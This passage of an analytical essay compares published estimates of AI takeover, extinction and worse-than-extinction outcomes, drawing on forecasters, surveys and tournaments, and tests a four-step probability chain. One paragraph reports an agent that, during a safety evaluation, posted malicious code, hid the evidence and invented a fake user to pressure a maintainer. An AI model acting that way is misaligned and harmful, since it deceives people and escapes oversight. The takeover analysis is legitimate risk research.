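So he thought a takeover was about as likely to leave most people alive as to kill them. He didn't say what life would be like for the survivors. One commenter asked him about s-risks, and another asked how the bad futures without mass death divided between something like *1984* and maximally efficient torture, but he doesn't appear to have answered either. He also warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure, and that an estimate of 50% one day might be 33% or 66% the next.

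Another participant in the discussion put takeover at 24%, and thought many people would live reasonably good lives in about half of those takeovers. This is one of the few published figures for the milder forms of human irrelevance. The same participant assigned a 33% chance to events not fitting any of their categories, which seems sensible.

Christiano has since become much more worried. In November 2026, he began the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and that he hopes it is lower because governments may slow development. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

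He also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so this is true only if each of them has at least a 20% chance of dying in an AI accident. That is about twice the 11% chance he gave in 2023 that most people would die because of a takeover.

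These warnings add little about what survivors would face. Christiano said a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died, which describes human irrelevance. One of his examples also fits the indifference argument better than step R. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts how a Claude agent posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, hid the evidence and created a fake user to pressure the software's maintainer. The agent deceived people because they were in its way, and nothing in the story suggests that it cared how they felt.

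In 2023, the forecaster Peter Wildeford divided the possibilities more finely, in what he called a very tentative forecast for the end of 2100. He gave a 9% chance to a world run by a rogue AI and a 1% chance to a rogue AI having killed everyone. If these outcomes are separate, his total for a rogue AI takeover is 10%, and everyone is dead by 2100 in only a tenth of those cases. The 9% would have to include neural torture and every form of human irrelevance.

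Wildeford gave another 6% to futures that are good for humans but contain some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds. This is the closest outcome in his forecast to an s-risk, but it excludes neural torture because it assumes people are doing well. He gave 73% to a world that looks broadly like 2023. That now seems high, given how fast AI has improved. Lowering it would raise the total probability of the other outcomes without necessarily changing their relative likelihoods.

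In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with Greenblatt about how many people a takeover would kill. Multiplying his 35% by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover gives about a 9% chance that AI takes over in the next decade and that this eventually leads to extinction.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

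Surveys reach many more people, but the questions are usually vaguer. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 people took part in 2023, about 15% of those invited. One set of questions was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents received slightly different versions, and the median answers were 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among those who had hardly thought about the subject before.

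The wording covers extinction, most forms of irrelevance and presumably neural torture. One respondent could have been thinking of extinction and another of humans losing power. AI Impacts accepts that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total, since some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their comments. Another question in the survey was about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction only as an example.

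In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, answered a very similar question about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. The attendees' answers were unsurprisingly higher than those of ordinary AI researchers, because most people who go to a summit on existential risk already think the risk is serious.

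A 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers came closer to comparing outcomes. The organisers asked 135 people which scenario would most likely be the cause if AI led to an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned AI, and the other two were war and deliberate misuse. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%, higher than for any of the named ones.

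But these scenarios differ in how the catastrophe happens, not in what happens to people. In one, for example, AIs that accidentally learned to seek influence leave humanity either extinct or permanently without influence. A respondent who considered neural torture likely could have recorded that view only under "other scenarios" or within a scenario that also included extinction. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was also only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant answering at random.

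The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave participants more time and a reason to be accurate. They included 80 superforecasters, who have good records on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

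Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. They may have been better forecasters in general, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom they may simply have known well.

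Some of the low figures reflect doubt that powerful AI would arrive in time. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked about extinction by 2100 if AI that could cheaply replace human labour arrived by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. When the deadline for extinction was extended to 2200, the medians rose to 3% and 7%. All of the tournament forecasts predate ChatGPT.

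The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. That definition is reasonable for most purposes, but it includes a case where an AI kills nearly everyone and keeps 4,000 people in agony.

*Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, uses an even broader definition of catastrophe. It counts any outcome that involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. This would include neural torture, but also a power failure that caused losses above $100 billion. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so defined, within five years.

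Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looks at past cases in which a more capable species appeared, and separately estimates how many existing species died out and how much of their resources the newcomer took. The weighted average for extinction is 6.69%, with a range from 0% to 67%.

One could extend this method by counting the species that a newcomer kept and altered. Humans have domesticated only a tiny fraction of mammal species, although those few now include an enormous number of animals. The fraction of species seems more relevant to estimating what would happen to a single species such as ours. But humans chose those species because they were useful, so what the comparison implies for us depends mostly on whether an AI would have a use for people.

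### Judgements about suffering risks

Writers on s-risks have mostly avoided numbers. Baumann, DiGiovanni and the Center on Long-Term Risk have described many ways vast suffering could come about, but none of them seems to have given a widely cited probability. When a LessWrong user asked how likely s-risks were compared with extinction, the main reply was that there was no consensus, although people commonly considered s-risks very unlikely. The user then asked for even a rough order of magnitude and doesn't appear to have received one. The person who replied was particularly worried about a sadistic human in charge of an obedient AI, which would not be an AI takeover.

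In a related published estimate, Tomasik put a 52% chance on human-controlled AI leading to less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AI. Even after years of thinking about the subject, he could hardly tell which would be worse. But his estimate covers the suffering of every kind of mind, not just people now alive.

Two better-known judgements appear to contradict each other. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

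Most of this disagreement comes from the definitions. Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk includes futures in which only a small fraction of an enormous population suffers severely. Most lives in such a future could be happy, so many people would prefer it to extinction. They also include suffering from economic competition or cruel entertainment, neither of which requires an AI takeover.

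They might still disagree somewhat if they used the same definition. 80,000 Hours suggests that s-risks may be rare because agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, though it isn't confident about this. It also notes that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks, which makes it hard to know how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor discuss a similar argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, that even a weak preference for creating pleasure over pain could lead to more happiness than suffering.

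They reply that competition can push a civilisation in directions nobody chose. They expect such changes to do more harm than good, because many things have to go right at once for people to live well. They also cite psychological research finding that bad events affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. Both points are relevant to step S, since they suggest that an AI that altered brains carelessly would be more likely to produce misery than joy. Neither point makes the AI more likely to keep people in the first place.

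### The estimates side by side

| Who | When | Event | Given what | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | Takeover | Nothing | 22% | Personal guess |
| Christiano | 2023 | Most people die because of a takeover | Nothing | 11% | Personal guess |
| Christiano, in Wells | 2026 | Takeover within three years | AI development at full speed | About 50% | Personal guess |
| Christiano, in Patel | 2026 | Takeover within a year | Nothing | About 10% | Personal guess |
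| Shlegeris | 2026 | Takeover within ten years | Nothing | 35% | Personal guess |
| Wildeford | 2023 | A rogue AI rules the world in 2100 | Nothing | 9% | Personal guess |
| Wildeford | 2023 | A rogue AI has killed everyone by 2100 | Nothing | 1% | Personal guess |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | 2025 | Extinction within 300 years | Takeover | 25% | Sum of guesses about separate causes |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | 2025 | Many deaths because AIs want to kill or drastically alter people | Takeover | 8% | Personal guess |
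| Kokotajlo | 2020 | A sign flip causes something worse than extinction | Nothing | 1 in 30,000 | Personal guess |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Nothing | 5% to 10% | Medians from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Nothing | 25% | Median of 59 answers |
| Safety and governance researchers | 2020 | One of three misaligned-AI scenarios | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 50% | Median of 75 respondents |
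| Superforecasters, in Hadshar | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | Nothing | 0.38% | Median in a tournament |
| AI experts, in Hadshar | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | Nothing | 3% | Median in a tournament |
| 80,000 Hours | Undated | Outcomes worse than extinction | Nothing | "Much lower" than extinction | Judgement without a number |
| Sotala and Gloor | 2017 | Any s-risk | Nothing | "Comparable" to extinction | Argument without a number |

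Ranking these rows by size would be misleading because Greenblatt's 25% assumes that a takeover has happened and the tournament experts' 3% doesn't. Multiplying Greenblatt's figure by the 10% chance of a rogue AI taking over in Wildeford's forecast gives 2.5%, slightly below the experts' 3%. Using Christiano's 22% from 2023 instead gives 5.5%.

The choice of event can also reverse a comparison. Wildeford's total for extinction or disempowerment by rogue AI is 10%, which is as high as any median in the AI Impacts survey, whose question also included severe disempowerment. If we used only his 1% for extinction, he would look less worried than the survey's median researcher. Deadlines vary too, from one year in Christiano's recent estimate to 300 years after takeover in Greenblatt's.

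None of these surveys asked separately about neural torture or about outcomes worse than extinction. AI Impacts could fix this fairly easily by asking a random group of respondents to divide their probability of disaster between death, loss of control and lasting severe suffering. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show how likely respondents think each outcome is.

### Putting numbers into the four steps

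Without such a survey, we can only try different numbers in the chain. The three sets below are illustrations that nobody has proposed as estimates. In each, we assume that a takeover has happened, and in the last row we compare the result with a 25% chance of extinction.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: the AI's goal concerns human states | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| K: it keeps living people, given R | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
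| M: it alters their brains, given R and K | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| S: the result is suffering, given R, K and M | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| **Neural torture** | 10^−7 | 3 × 10^−4 | 1.6 × 10^−2 |
| Forced contentment | 10^−5 | 5.7 × 10^−3 | 6.4 × 10^−2 |
| How many times as likely extinction is | 2.5 million | About 830 | About 16 |

The high result is 160,000 times the low one, even though no single input differs by more than a factor of 40. Someone slightly more pessimistic about each step could reach a very different answer.

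The order of the outcomes is much less sensitive. For neural torture to be as likely as a 25% chance of extinction, the four steps would need an average probability of about 71%, since 0.71^4 is roughly 0.25. Even if R were one half, which is about as high as the evidence on training seems to allow, the other three steps would have to average about 79%. This would require that an AI with a goal about people usually keeps them, usually alters them and usually makes them suffer. But substitutes that need fewer resources would satisfy many such goals, and most of the rest favour pleasure or approval.

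With Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of takeover, the middle set gives an overall probability of about 1 in 15,000, and the high set gives about 1 in 280. His later estimates would raise both probabilities.

### When the steps depend on each other

It is easy to get the later inputs wrong by picturing the same ordinary AI at every step. Suppose that the low set describes 999 out of every 1,000 AIs that might take over, and that the remaining one is spiteful towards people. Its goal certainly concerns them. Say it has a 50% chance of keeping them alive, then a 50% chance of altering their brains, and then a 90% chance of making them suffer. The total becomes

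0.999 × 10^−7 + 0.001 × (1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^−4

That is more than 2,000 times the original answer, because of one AI in a thousand. The correct inputs for the whole group change as follows:

| Step | Low set alone | With one spiteful AI in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1% | 1.1% |
| K given R | 1% | 5.5% |
| M given R and K | 10% | 43% |
| S given R, K and M | 1% | 87% |

R hardly changes, but every later step removes more of the ordinary AIs than of the spiteful ones. An AI that has kept people and altered their brains has about a 96% chance of being spiteful. Anyone still assuming an ordinary AI would put S at 1%, which is far too low. It is safer to calculate a separate chain for each cause of suffering and add the results.

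Dependence can also lower the product. An AI that insists on real, living people may well care about them in more detail and notice sooner that they are miserable. The same feature would then raise K and lower S.

Uncertainty about the inputs has a separate effect. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that the spread around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate itself, because most models of AI catastrophe need several steps to come true. Suppose we can't tell whether each of the four probabilities is 1% or 50%, and consider both equally likely. The average for each step is 25.5%, and if the uncertainties are independent, the average product is

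0.255^4 ≈ 0.0042

or about 0.4%. But in the most typical case, two of the probabilities are high and two are low, which gives a product of only 1 in 40,000. More than 90% of the average comes from the one case in 16 in which all four are high. So someone could think that the risk is probably negligible and still be right to use 0.4% when deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

The average rises to about 3% if the four probabilities are either all high or all low, which could happen if each depends on how human-like AI goals turn out to be. Most people who multiply four best guesses ignore this possibility.

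### How far to trust very small probabilities

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this fairly quickly, but a probability of one in a million is far harder to check. It would take about three million independent forecasts of the same kind, with no failures, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. In the 2020 discussion of sign flips, Shah applied a similar test to himself and doubted that he could make a million statements of a given type and be wrong about only one.

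An argument for a tiny probability may also be mistaken. Suppose an argument implies that neural torture has a one in ten million chance, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious error, in which case the probability is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 10^−7 + 0.01 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−5

or about a hundred times the argument's own answer. This is a good reason to distrust the low set as a final estimate, though it isn't a reason to prefer any particular higher number.

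The way a question is asked can change the probabilities people give. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the usual format. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, because it knows of only one such finding and people who have thought a lot about AI's effects don't give lower figures than others. But the effect could still matter for estimates of neural torture, since most people would presumably start from a very small number.

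The tournament's superforecasters may have been overconfident. In 2022, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. Anyone who accepts both that figure and Christiano's recent 10% for takeover within a year must believe that such a takeover had at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone by 2030. Christiano could be wrong, but the superforecasters needed to be extremely sure that no such risk would appear within eight years.

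*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people should stop relying on these numbers for extinction. A figure for neural torture would be even weaker, since it requires an estimate of takeover and then four more guesses. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that such figures have little empirical evidence behind them. He accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends also using other tools for handling uncertainty. For neural torture, the numbers seem more useful for showing which step people disagree about than for measuring how worried to be.

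The remaining dispute is whether an outcome this bad deserves attention even if its probability is tiny. In the middle set, extinction is 830 times as likely as neural torture, so neural torture contributes more expected harm for anyone who considers it more than 830 times as bad. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over $5. Shah said that he might give the stranger's claim a probability of one in a million and still wouldn't pay, and that nobody should act on such a figure if it reflects only discomfort with smaller ones. Kokotajlo replied that his own estimate rested on concrete evidence, the GPT-2 bug, and that even a one-in-a-million chance of something so terrible would justify more attention. Another user pointed out that the comparison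 is misleading because paying the mugger would encourage more threats, whereas checking code for errors would not. Kokotajlo has the better case when a precaution takes little effort and there is some evidence for the danger. People reasonably fasten their seat belts for short drives on which the chance of dying is well below one in a million. Shah's objection is much stronger against giving up large benefits because of a number like the 10^−7 in the low set, which comes entirely from multiplying guesses.
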